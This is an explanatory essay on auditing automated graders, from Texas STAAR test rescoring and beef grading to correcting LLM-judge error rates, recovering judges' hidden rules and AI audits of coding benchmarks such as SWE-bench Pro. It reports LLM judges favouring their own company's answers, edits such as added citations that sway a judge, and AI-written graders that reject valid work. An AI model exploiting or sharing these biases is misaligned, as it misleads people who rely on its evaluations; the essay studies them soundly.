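Texas uses software to score about three-quarters of the written answers on its STAAR school tests. Its makers built it from thousands of answers that people had graded. Parents and school districts can ask for a person to rescore a test. According to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), parents and districts had submitted about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests by late July 2025, and 28% of those submitted had received a new score. In Dallas the figure was 35% of 5,420 tests, down from about 43%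 the year before.

These figures do not show how often the software is wrong, because districts tend to submit the tests they expect to gain from, and people originally scored some of those tests. Texas charges $50 for each test whose score does not change, so the Dallas district risked about $176,000 on its unsuccessful appeals. A Dallas principal doubted that parents at the school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk the $50 themselves.

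Scores also can't fall on appeal. Suppose two equally good markers disagree at random, and the second gives a higher score 30% of the time and a lower score 30% of the time. Then 30% of appeals will succeed even though the first marker was no worse than the second. In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against districts that had sued over the scoring, and said that rescoring can show whether the software and a person agree, but not necessarily which one was right.

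The Dallas results for third grade are harder to explain this way. The district submitted about 450 third-grade tests. Of these, 85% gained points, and nearly 40% gained at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Random disagreement between equally strict markers cannot raise the scores of more than half of a random sample. But Dallas chose which tests to submit, perhaps because their scores looked suspiciously low, so we can't infer the error rate for third grade as a whole from these results.

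The roughly 6,200 changed scores are 0.2% of all the reading test scores. If every change was right, at least 0.2% of the tests had scores that were too low, but the appeals provide no evidence about the 99% of tests that nobody submitted.

Texas has since made rescoring less dependent on who asks for it. Starting with the December 2025 tests, people automatically rescore essays by students who are one point short of the next level, according to the state's notice *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. This helps students whose parents wouldn't pay for an appeal, but students just below a cut-off aren't a random sample either.

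In September 2026 The Texas Tribune reported on a much broader review, in which experts checked more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores of 1.7%. They reviewed answers of a word, number or phrase, and could give credit for "ferst" when the stored answer was "first". The essay-scoring software had not graded any of these answers, so the gap between 1.7% and 28% doesn't show how much the choice of appeals matters. It does show why nobody should apply one overturn rate to every test.

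Appeals against deleted social media posts have the same problem. Suppose a platform deletes 100,000 posts, users appeal 1,000 of the deletions, and the platform restores 400 posts. The overturn rate is 40%, but the platform has found errors in only 0.4% of its deletions and has not checked the 99,000 that nobody appealed. Some users who didn't appeal will have agreed with the deletion, while others never noticed it or expected to lose. Appeals are more useful for finding the kinds of mistake a grader makes, and a random sample of its rejections can then show how common each kind is.

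### Correcting an LLM judge's acceptance rate

An organisation can have an LLM judge grade thousands of items and use a smaller number of human labels to correct the judge's overall acceptance rate. Let q be the share of all items that the judge accepts, s the share of good items it accepts, and a the share of bad items it accepts. If t is the true share of good items, the apparent defect rate formula from factory inspection becomes, in terms of acceptances,

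q = s × t + a × (1 − t)

Solving this for t gives

t = (q − a) / (s − a)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a judge accepts 80% of good items, 10% of bad items and 66% of items overall, the true share of good items is (66 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 80%. In every 100 items, this judge rejects 16 of the 80 good ones and 18 of the 20 bad ones, so nearly half of its rejections are wrong, but the formula can't identify which ones.

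People have to label some items to estimate s and a. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include the uncertainty from this step in the margin of error. It suggests starting with about ten good and ten bad items, then labelling more of whichever kind adds more to the uncertainty.

The correction works badly if the judge can hardly tell good items from bad, because s and a are then close together and dividing by their small difference magnifies every error in the estimates. It also fails if the judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in a batch of conversations with AI agents, and the corrected count was still zero, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

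The formula also assumes that the judge accepts good items and bad items at the same rates in the new batch as in the labelled sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied heavily on this assumption, because it measured a judge's error rates on 164 pairs of items from scientific reviews and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. The share of good items can change without breaking the assumption, but a change in the kinds of good item can break it. Suppose the judge in the example often rejects good items in an unusual format, and a new batch contains so many of these that the judge accepts only 60% of the good items. If 80% of the batch is good, the judge will accept 50% of it, and the formula will estimate the share of good items at 57%.

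### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels themselves as the starting point and the judge's verdicts to improve on them. People label a random sample from the batch. The auditor then compares the judge's acceptance rate on that sample with its rate on the whole batch. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a simple form of the calculation:

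estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the batch − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose people accept 78% of the sample, while the judge accepts 63% of the sample and 66% of the batch. The judge's rates suggest that the sample was slightly worse than the batch, so the estimate should be higher than 78%. To get it, we multiply the 3-point difference between the judge's rates by a number λ and add the result to the human rate. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 79.5%. λ should be higher for a better judge and zero for a useless one, so that a useless judge leaves the human rate unchanged.

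The table below shows what 200 random human labels achieve with the judge from the earlier example, assuming that 80% of items are good and the judge has graded a very large batch.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Use the human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Use them to estimate s and a, then apply the formula | ±7.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, with λ at 0.5 | ±4.5 points |

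The formula does worse here than ignoring the judge, but an organisation may be able to reuse the estimates of s and a for other batches if the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference needs a new random sample for each batch.

### When a judge saves human work

Choi and colleagues tested the correction formula in October 2026 with eight models that judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. For each of the 56 pairings, they compared the number of human labels needed to correct the judge with the number needed for an equally precise random check. Correcting the judge took fewer labels in only six pairings, and in none on a set of questions with images.

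Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers but would have required four times as many human labels as a random check. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 81% of the time. The best result came when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which reduced the number of human labels needed by about 31%.

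The comparison somewhat favours the judges, because it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure *a*. But it tests only the formula, and prediction-powered inference might have saved labels in more of the pairings. Newer models may also be better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Choi and colleagues also give a sample size that works for any true rate. The rate found in a random sample of 738 items will be within 5 percentage points of the true rate at least 95% of the time. If the true rate is about 80%, roughly 250 items are usually enough.

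They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels spread equally over the groups, the typical error was 4.6 points. It fell to 2.5 points when larger groups received more labels. An auditor who wants to find errors in a small group should instead sample that group heavily, then give its results less weight when calculating the overall rate.

### Audits that can stop at any time

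Auditors usually look at their results as they arrive and would like to stop once the answer is clear. With an ordinary margin of error this is a mistake, because someone who keeps checking is more likely to stop when the figures happen to be misleading. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows auditors to check results as they arrive and stop early.

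A computer randomly selects whether each new item goes to a person for labeling. Every item has some chance of being selected, and that chance is higher when the human label is hard to predict. As in the lender example, labels that were less likely to be collected get more weight.

The method then tests each possible value of the true rate by making an imaginary $1 bet against it. If the value is correct, the bet is fair and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Once the money reaches $20, the method rules out that value. The remaining values form a range that the auditor can rely on at any time.

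In one test, Gao and colleagues estimated how often an LLM judge agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. They needed about 870 human labels to get a range 10 percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. But being able to stop at any time requires more labels. If the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and checks the result only once, a plain random sample of about 360 gives a range of that width.

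The guarantee holds even if the LLM judges are biased, because it comes from choosing items at random. Bad judges only increase the number of human labels needed. In simulations, concentrating on items where the judges disagreed worked markedly worse than choosing items at random. The method assumes that the human labels are correct and that the mix of items stays the same during the audit.

### How many rejections to review

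An organisation first has to decide what share of rejections it can tolerate being wrong. About 60 reviews that find no wrong rejections are enough to put the share below 5%, and 300 to put it below 1%. To apply the 1% limit to each of ten suppliers, it needs 3,000 in total.

A reviewer who mistakes 2% of bad items for good ones will wrongly mark about six of 300 correct rejections as errors. A second reviewer should check those six and some of the rejections that the first reviewer upheld.

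Such calculations can't show in advance whether a filter's errors are spread evenly or fall on a few kinds of item. To find out, an organisation could review every rejection from one ordinary week, then draw thousands of small samples from the results to see how large a sample must be to usually reveal the important errors. Choi and colleagues did this with exam questions, where a complete answer key let them repeat each audit 5,000 times. A filter has no answer key, so the organisation should also let some of that week's rejected items through, if that is safe, and compare the outcomes with the reviewers' decisions.

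## Whether an unstated rule can be recovered from past decisions

An organisation that finds unexplained rejections will want to know what rule its grader is following. People who trust the written specification tend to think anyone with enough past decisions can write out the rule, while those who trust graders think part of it can't be put into words, because a grader may recognise "modest" marbling without being able to explain how.

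### Reading a grader's policy from decisions

Judgment analysis, the older way to look for such a rule, describes a grader's policy as a set of weights on the features of each item. An analyst records those features and the grader's verdict for many items, then uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the verdicts.

Suppose a teacher gives 40 to an essay with neither a clear argument nor proper citations, 50 to one with only the citations, 70 to one with only the argument, and 80 to one with both. If each feature counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the marks fit this rule:

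mark = 40 + 30 × argument + 10 × citations

The teacher may sincerely believe that the two matter equally, but the marks give the argument three times the weight.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, applied the method to 63 researchers at Duke University, who rated research ideas on eight qualities and gave each an overall score from 0 to 10. Applicability and clarity carried the most weight. An idea rated one standard deviation higher on clarity scored about 0.55 points higher overall, compared with 0.44 for originality. But the same people rated the qualities and the whole idea, so a researcher who liked an idea may have rated it higher on every quality.

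The method runs into trouble when two features go together. In these essays, every page brings one more source.

| Essay | Pages | Sources | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 60 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 70 |

The teacher might be starting from 40 marks and adding 5 per page, 5 per source, or 2.5 for each. All three rules fit the past marks perfectly, and a thousand more essays with as many sources as pages would not show which one the teacher uses. A six-page essay with two sources would, because it would get 70 under the first rule, 50 under the second and 60 under the third.

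Features are rarely perfectly correlated, so a regression can usually estimate the weight of each one, though the estimates may be imprecise. If page count and number of sources have a correlation of 0.9, the analyst needs about five times as many essays to estimate each weight as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated. Collecting more essays does not help to estimate the weight of a feature that nobody recorded.

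### The hidden cut-offs of beef graders

In *Exploring the Existence of Grader Bias in Beef Grading*, Jang, Ishdorj and colleagues (2017) tried to recover the marbling cut-offs that USDA graders used in practice. Their records covered 134,451 carcasses from two large Midwest packing plants from May 2005 to October 2008. Of these, 18,080 had both a grader's call and a camera's score.

In their model, a grader sees the camera's score plus some random error and compares the result with private cut-offs. They calculated which cut-offs made the graders' actual calls most probable. The table converts their results to the marbling scale on which Choice begins at 400.

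| Grade | Official minimum | Recovered cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Select | 300 | 218 |
| Choice | 400 | 350 |
| Prime | 700 | 790 |

The graders graded 70% of the carcasses Choice, compared with 51% for the cameras, and gave Choice to about two-thirds of the carcasses that the cameras graded Select. At prices then, using the cameras' grades would have cost producers and packers a combined total of about $3 per hundred pounds, or about $25 for an 850-pound carcass.

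Jang and colleagues think graders avoided extreme grades, which is called central tendency bias. Packing plants employed people to spot doubtful grades and ask for a regrade, and Choice was the grade least likely to bring complaints because it earned neither a premium nor a discount. The recovered Choice line was also lower in summer (332) than in winter (381), perhaps because graders were busier in summer, though only 650 of the carcasses came from winter.

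The estimate that graders used a cut-off of 790 for Prime doesn't fit the study's own counts well. Graders with that cut-off should have refused Prime to most carcasses that the cameras scored between 700 and 790. But they called 395 carcasses Prime, while the cameras called only 192 Prime, and they agreed with the cameras on 75% of those 192. The evidence that graders avoided the lowest grade is stronger, since they called only 82 carcasses Standard and the cameras called 2,178 Standard. The graders seem to have been generous at every level, which explains the counts more simply than a dislike of extremes.

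Jang and colleagues also warn that the camera's grade is not the true grade. Their model allows for random differences between the two but assumes they average zero. If a camera scored every carcass 50 points too low, graders who followed the official Choice line exactly would appear to be using a cutoff of 350.

The recovered Choice line rose from 287 in 2005 to 397 in 2008, and Jang and colleagues suggest that graders became more careful during the financial crisis. But the average camera score in the data rose by a similar amount over the same period, from 353 to 477. Cattle are unlikely to have gained more than a whole degree of marbling in three years. A change in the cameras' settings, or in which carcasses had camera scores, could explain much of both increases without any change in the graders.

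### Changing one feature and regrading

An auditor can test which feature of a text an AI grader rewards by changing that feature and resubmitting the text. For example, to find out whether the grader rewards pages or sources, the auditor can delete four sources from a six-page essay that scored 70 and submit it again. If the mark falls to 50, the grader was counting sources, and if it stays at 70, the grader was counting pages.

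In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in both directions on reward models, which score chatbot answers so that developers can train chatbots to write better ones. A language model looked at two answers and proposed a feature that might explain why one had scored higher. Another model then added the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passed only if adding the feature raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

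GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Explanations from models that He and colleagues had trained on the results of earlier tests passed 38% to 48% of the time. So more than half of the explanations failed, even though the models were given both answers. Some may have failed only because the rewriting was clumsy.

Small changes can be enough for a test. One of the study's examples changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy", which sounds more decisive but contains no new information. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes similar edits for LLM judges, such as adding a plausible academic citation or a note that the author has carefully revised the answer.

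However, it is hard to change only one feature of an answer, since adding a citation, for example, also makes the answer longer. *BiasScope* (2026) therefore requires each rewrite to keep the original's meaning, the exact wording of its final answer and, unless the test is about length, its approximate length. Another safeguard is a placebo edit, which makes a similar change without the feature being tested. If a citation raises the score by 3 points and a neutral sentence of the same length raises it by 2, only about 1 point is due to the citation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) concludes that researchers need matched placebo edits for each criterion to establish that a new version of a judge weighs the criteria differently.

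An auditor can also keep the answer the same and change the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with 1,000 conversations about health, reversing the meaning of the criterion each time. A judge that followed the rubric would have reversed every verdict, but the model Gemma reversed only 17% of its verdicts and LLaMA 32%. A weak model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, though the researchers checked some of them by hand. In most cases, something other than the written criterion seems to have decided the verdict.

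### Having a model propose the rules

A single-feature test needs a suspect. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, used a language model to find suspects in a set of past choices between two answers. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers train a model with a written list of principles. Here the choices come first, and the method works backwards to the list:

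1. A model reads each pair and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar rules together.
3. It keeps one rule from each group.
4. A model applies each rule to all the pairs, which shows how often the rule agrees with the original choices.
5. The rules that help most become the final list.

Findeis and colleagues then gave the list to an LLM judge and counted how many new choices it predicted correctly. They used AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. An LLM judge did well on these data even without a list, because its default choices resembled people's, so the list could add little. For a harder test, the researchers reversed every human choice. With rules recovered from 65 pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices in 65 new pairs, compared with 27% without the rules.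 With 324 pairs for recovering the rules and another 324 for testing, it matched 61% with the rules and 34% without them.

So the method can recover part, but not all, of a rule that the model would not have guessed. Findeis and colleagues add that several lists of rules may fit the same choices equally well, and that a rule can match people's choices without being the reason for them. Some of their lists favoured wordy answers, which the people choosing probably never meant to reward.

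In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find 32 features, each a way in which the two answers in a pair tended to differ. A typical pair had about four of them. A language model then described each feature in words, and another checked the description on 300 other pairs. As in judgment analysis, the researchers then regressed people's choices on the features, controlling for length, but no analyst had to think of the features first.

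They applied the method to seven collections of human preferences. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the readable features scored 0.67 on average at predicting people's choices. A reward model, which gives no reasons, scored 0.77, so the features captured about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. In 5,000 cases where people had explained their choice, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the features present, compared with 33% for features picked at random from those that were absent.

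### The hidden preferences of LLM judges

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied much the same method to three LLM judges that are now about a year old: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The judges compared 27,734 pairs of answers that people had also judged. All three preferred answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's own models 12 percentage points more often than people did.

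The differences were larger on questions from Reddit about academic life and the law, where GPT-5.1 agreed with the site's users only about 30% of the time. For example, users liked legal answers that pointed to outside resources, but GPT-5.1 marked them down. Agreement was about 70% on general questions, so a company that had checked this judge only on those would not have expected so much disagreement. Judges also differ from one another. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three judges favoured longer answers and a fourth did not.

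Wedgwood and colleagues also compared ways of extracting the features, and this comparison bears directly on the dispute.

| How the researchers found the 32 features | Features with a reliable description | Score for predicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| From differences between answers | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| From a network trained to predict the verdicts | 0–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

The features people could interpret predicted the verdicts much less well than the ones they mostly couldn't. This gives some support to the view that part of a standard can't be written down. But the second network captured more of the judges' rule, so the difficulty may lie in describing the rule, and better descriptions might narrow the gap.

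*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examined 64 models and found that their internal activity often contained enough information to match human judgments, even when the models' verdicts were wrong. It is not yet known whether the judges used that information, so examining a judge's internal activity does not settle whether its unstated rule can be recovered either.

### When the criteria change during grading

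All these methods assume there is one rule to find. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) cast doubt on this with a study of nine software practitioners who built automatic checks for a language model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from a tweet and describe each. The practitioners marked outputs good or bad while a program called EvalGen looked for checks that agreed with their marks.

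Five of the nine practitioners changed their criteria as they went, which the study calls criteria drift. They added criteria when they found new kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two practitioners at first rejected any output in which an entity was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One practitioner said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another admitted to marking an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

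People also meant different things by the same words. All nine wanted no hashtags in the results. One meant that the model should ignore #Nike altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the hashtag character, which suited only the second.

The practitioners had at most 40 minutes, and their criteria might have settled with more time. According to the study, this is doubtful because they were adjusting their criteria to the model's outputs, and a new model would produce different outputs.

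A rule is harder to recover if the grader's standard drifts. If a grader required "all proper nouns" for the first 50 outputs and "most" for the next 50, a regression on all 100 would produce a compromise between the two that the grader never used. Drift also makes it risky to fix a standard before grading begins. An organisation could instead draft its criteria, try them on a varied sample and revise them before publishing them. It should then regrade the sample under the final version, since the early verdicts followed a different rule.

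Later work suggests that some parts of a standard are steadier than others. Zhang and colleagues had their scientists rate one idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The scores varied so much that an individual's rating had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the researchers could be confident it had really changed. But the weights on the eight qualities did not change significantly. The researchers had supplied those qualities, so the scientists couldn't add their own partway through, as the practitioners in the 2024 study did.

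Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The scientists rated the new ideas 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but they also rated the unchanged idea 0.44 points higher than before, so there was no clear improvement.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) accepts that people discover criteria by looking at examples but argues that a list of criteria becomes a scoring rule only when the criteria are combined into rules that cover every case. For example, a grader who wants mostly proper nouns and no hashtags still has to decide what to do with an output that meets only one of those criteria.

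### Testing a recovered rule

Different rules can fit the same past decisions, so a good fit is only weak evidence that a proposed rule is the one the grader uses. A better test is to write the rule down and check whether it predicts the grader's decisions on new items where the candidate rules give different results. For example, long essays with few sources can help distinguish a rule based on length from one based on the number of sources.

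No rule can perfectly predict an inconsistent grader. Suppose a grader judges the same 200 items twice and gives the same verdict on 90% of them. If the grader is equally likely to make a mistake on any item, even a perfect rule would match only about 95% of the verdicts, so a written rule that matches 93% captures nearly all of the standard. If several analysts with plenty of data can't write a rule that matches more than 75%, those who trust graders have a good case that part of the standard can't be put into words, at least for now.

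Once the organisation can read the rule, it also has to decide whether to endorse it. A rule can describe past decisions accurately and still be a bad rule, as at St George's. Movva and colleagues found a similar problem in votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. An answer that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, and the winner was often a harmful answer to a request that the other model had rightly refused. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and trained a reward model on the revised data. This raised its accuracy on a safety test from 9% to 46% without harming its other abilities.

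People sometimes reject a recovered rule because it misdescribes what they were doing. In another of the collections, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the people choosing placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the answers and concluded that people were probably objecting to mentions of sustainability that had nothing to do with the question. An auditor could test whether people object to the irrelevance or to sustainability itself by collecting choices on questions where sustainability is relevant.

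## Whether AI systems can audit automated graders

An AI auditor can read everything a grader does, while people usually check only a sample. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models read the tests for 1,343 programming tasks at a total cost of $94, or about 7 cents a task. At that price, a company could have a model read every rejected item, not only the ones that someone appeals.

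The main objection to using an AI auditor is that it may share the grader's blind spots. If an LLM judge marks down essays in an unusual format, another model trained on similar text may find the low marks reasonable. If a task description is vague, the auditor may make the same guess about its meaning as the grader and so not notice that it is vague.

### What agreement between models is worth

Researchers can measure shared errors by giving several models the same items and counting how often they are wrong together. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two of n judges, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

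n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten models choose the better of two answers and found that they were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.2 between them. At that correlation, even 100 judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to about two independent judges, and that adding judges beyond five brought almost no improvement.

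Using models from different companies helps only somewhat. In the ten-judge study, the errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two copies of one model that differed only in the random numbers used in training.

Models also tend to make the same guesses about vague instructions. An auditor might ask a model to write the same program many times and treat differences between the versions as a sign that the description is unclear. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that models often settle on a single wrong reading instead. This happened on over 10% of the tasks in one well-known benchmark and 32% in another.

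These experiments involved choosing answers and writing programs, so they don't show how often auditors miss the same faults in a grader. Recent audits of coding tests provide more direct evidence.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended a harder benchmark called SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published that July, describes OpenAI's later audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. By then, the share of those tasks that the best models solved had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

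An automated filter first read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways:

- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and search the project's code for conventions that would settle an apparent gap in the instructions. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This route judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
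- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken. On 8 July 2026 it withdrew its recommendation of Pro, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

The agents were more cautious than the engineers about reporting faults and, if anything, too forgiving. The largest difference was over tests that were too weak. The engineers most often chose this fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' route gave 4.1%.

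The two routes were not fully independent. Each engineer formed an opinion before seeing the AI's analysis, but could consult it before choosing a final label. More importantly, neither route covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed. If a tenth of those were also broken, the engineers' total would rise from 34% to about 40%. OpenAI could have checked this by giving the engineers a random sample of the unflagged tasks, mixed in with the flagged ones so they couldn't tell which were which.

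### The Spec-Test Coverage Gap

Aggarwal and Hu looked for only one fault, the overspecified test. They asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the task description but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. They then asked the models whether all the fixes would pass the tests if each developer wrote a correct one.

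The model lists everything the tests require and marks each requirement as settled by the description, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open requirement, it describes a reasonable fix that would fail the tests, or explains why there isn't one. It then scores the task from 1 to 4.

| Score | What the tests require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the description states | Users report that clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test checks that the queue is empty |
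| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | Users report that 2.5 rounds wrongly, and the test also tries −2.5 |
| 3 | One visible choice among several good ones | Users ask for a clear error message, and the test demands exact wording |
| 4 | A particular way of writing the fix | The test calls an internal function that the description never mentions |

The study counts a task as overspecified only if both models give it a 3 or a 4. One such task involved a date-selection form that crashed when someone entered a very large year. The test requires the repaired form to return the text "0-0-0", which the description never mentions. A developer could reasonably return what the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, but would then fail the test.

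The models did not see the rest of the project's code or the original fix. In a side experiment on 138 tasks, showing them the original fix did not measurably change their accuracy. This is mildly encouraging, because knowing one solution can easily mislead a reviewer.

### How often the two models were right

Aggarwal and Hu used tasks whose tests other people had already judged. For known bad tests, they used 112 tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified after all three reviewers objected to the tests, and 75 Pro tasks that another research team had repaired because their tests were too narrow. For known good tests, they used 157 Verified tasks that all three reviewers had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 AI systems had solved, with differing fixes. They wrote their instructions to the models using 40% of these tasks, then scored the models once on the rest.

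| | Flagged, of 112 known bad | Flagged, of 94 known good |
|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 100 (89%) | 4 (4%) |
| GPT alone | 105 (94%) | 17 (18%) |
| Both | 100 (89%) | 4 (4%) |

These are good results, but requiring both models to agree was no different from using Claude alone, because GPT flagged every task that Claude flagged. The rule is still useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which model will raise more false alarms.

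The models also tended to miss the same tasks. Claude missed 12 of the bad tasks and GPT missed 7, and all 7 were among Claude's 12. An auditor who treated the models as independent would expect less than 1% of the bad tasks to be missed by both models, but about 6% were. The overlap might be because the tests in those tasks are hard to judge, or because the human labels are wrong.

The four false alarms may not all be mistakes. In each case, both models pointed to a specific choice that the description leaves open, such as the order of a list. Nearly all the top AI systems passed these tests, but they may just have made the same choice as the original programmer, and a human programmer might well have chosen differently.

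The models caught 97% of the bad tasks from OpenAI's collection but only 78% of those from Pro. Aggarwal and Hu attribute the gap to Pro's longer descriptions, which specify more of what the tests check. The models may also have seen OpenAI's 2024 reviews during training, which would make the older tasks easier.

### How common the fault is

The two models flagged 117 of Verified's 500 tasks (23%) and 258 of Pro's 731 (35%). Correcting for the measured error rates barely changes the Verified figure. The Pro figure is less certain because there were no known good Pro tasks to test the models on. If the models catch 78% of bad Pro tasks, the true share of bad tasks is about 42% if they wrongly flag 4% of good ones and about 32% if they wrongly flag 15%.

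The top 30 systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others. The difference remained large among tasks of similar difficulty. But this doesn't show that the failed fixes were correct, because the models might have flagged tasks that were hard for some other reason.

### Loosening the tests

To find out whether the flagged tests had rejected good work, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them to remove requirements that the description left open. A computer then checked that at least one test still failed on the unrepaired code, and that the original fix and the AI fixes that had passed before still passed. Claude declined to change anything for 15 of the 108 tasks.

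They then reran 2,186 fixes that had failed the original tests, all by the top 30 systems, and 1,331 (61%) now passed. If all 1,331 were correct, each of the 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 solved tasks, and 28 would change rank.

However, loosening any test lets more programs through, whether or not the test was too strict. Aggarwal and Hu therefore repeated the procedure on control tasks that neither model had flagged.

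| Tests | Instructions to Claude | Failed fixes that now passed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Loosen them, given the auditors' explanations | 61% of 2,186 |
| Flagged | Loosen them if necessary, with no explanations | 49% of 2,186 |
| Not flagged | Loosen them if necessary, with no explanations | 0% of 417 |
| Not flagged | Loosen one requirement regardless | 29% of 417 |

The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks because Claude had already helped decide that these tests were sound. When it left every one of them unchanged, it was partly repeating that judgment. The 29% is a better comparison. Most of those passes came from five tasks, and on the other 74 only 8% of failed fixes passed. Aggarwal and Hu read some of the newly passing fixes for the five tasks. In four of the tasks, the fixes solved the reported problem but missed a related case, so forced loosening had let through incomplete work.

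The same thing can happen on flagged tasks. Users of pylint, which checks Python code, asked for the program to stop storing data in its own folder in the home directory and to follow a standard that puts such data in ~/.local/share. The original test instead required the folder for temporary cached files, and all 30 systems failed. The new test accepts almost any folder with pylint in its name, and all 30 now pass. It correctly accepts a fix that uses ~/.local/share, but it would also accept /tmp/pylint, which nobody had asked for.

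So the 61% is an upper limit on the share of correct fixes, as Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge. The difference of 32 percentage points from the forced control tasks, with a margin of error from 14 to 50, is still good evidence that many flagged tests were too strict. Maintainers could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of the newly passing fixes. Some of those fixes would probably fail human review, since METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the original tests.

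### When AI writes the grader

An auditor who finds a bad grader may want an AI system to write a better one. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this on 222 tasks, such as cancelling a booking or repairing a program. An agent received the instructions for a task and wrote a program to grade other agents' solutions. The researchers ran that program on solutions the agent had not seen, including valid but unusual ones and deliberate attempts to cheat.

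All 19 models wrote graders that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, the graders rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Graders written by GPT-6-astra, the best model overall, rejected 95% of invalid solutions and accepted 67% of valid ones.

In the records Yin and colleagues examined, graders that rejected everything accounted for 88% to 96% of false rejections. An owner could catch such a grader by submitting one solution known to be correct, but someone who tested it only with bad work would think it was perfect.

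Yin and colleagues then read the code of 16 faulty graders to find the checks responsible.

| The grader's check | What it wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| A list of permitted actions in a banking task | Looking up a customer's past disputes, which the rules allowed |
| A list of words that identify office items in a shop | All nine valid solutions, because the list left out headphones |
| A ban on editing certain folders in a plotting program | Valid repairs in the folder for 3D charts |
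| A rule that currencies must use standard codes | Other permitted ways of writing the currency |

The agents had tested their graders before submitting them. In eight of the 16 cases, they tried only solutions that the faulty check allowed. One agent wrote a repair in one file, confirmed that the grader accepted it, and never tried a repair in another file, which the grader would have wrongly rejected. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the fault, because the agent's test solutions rested on the same assumption as its grader.

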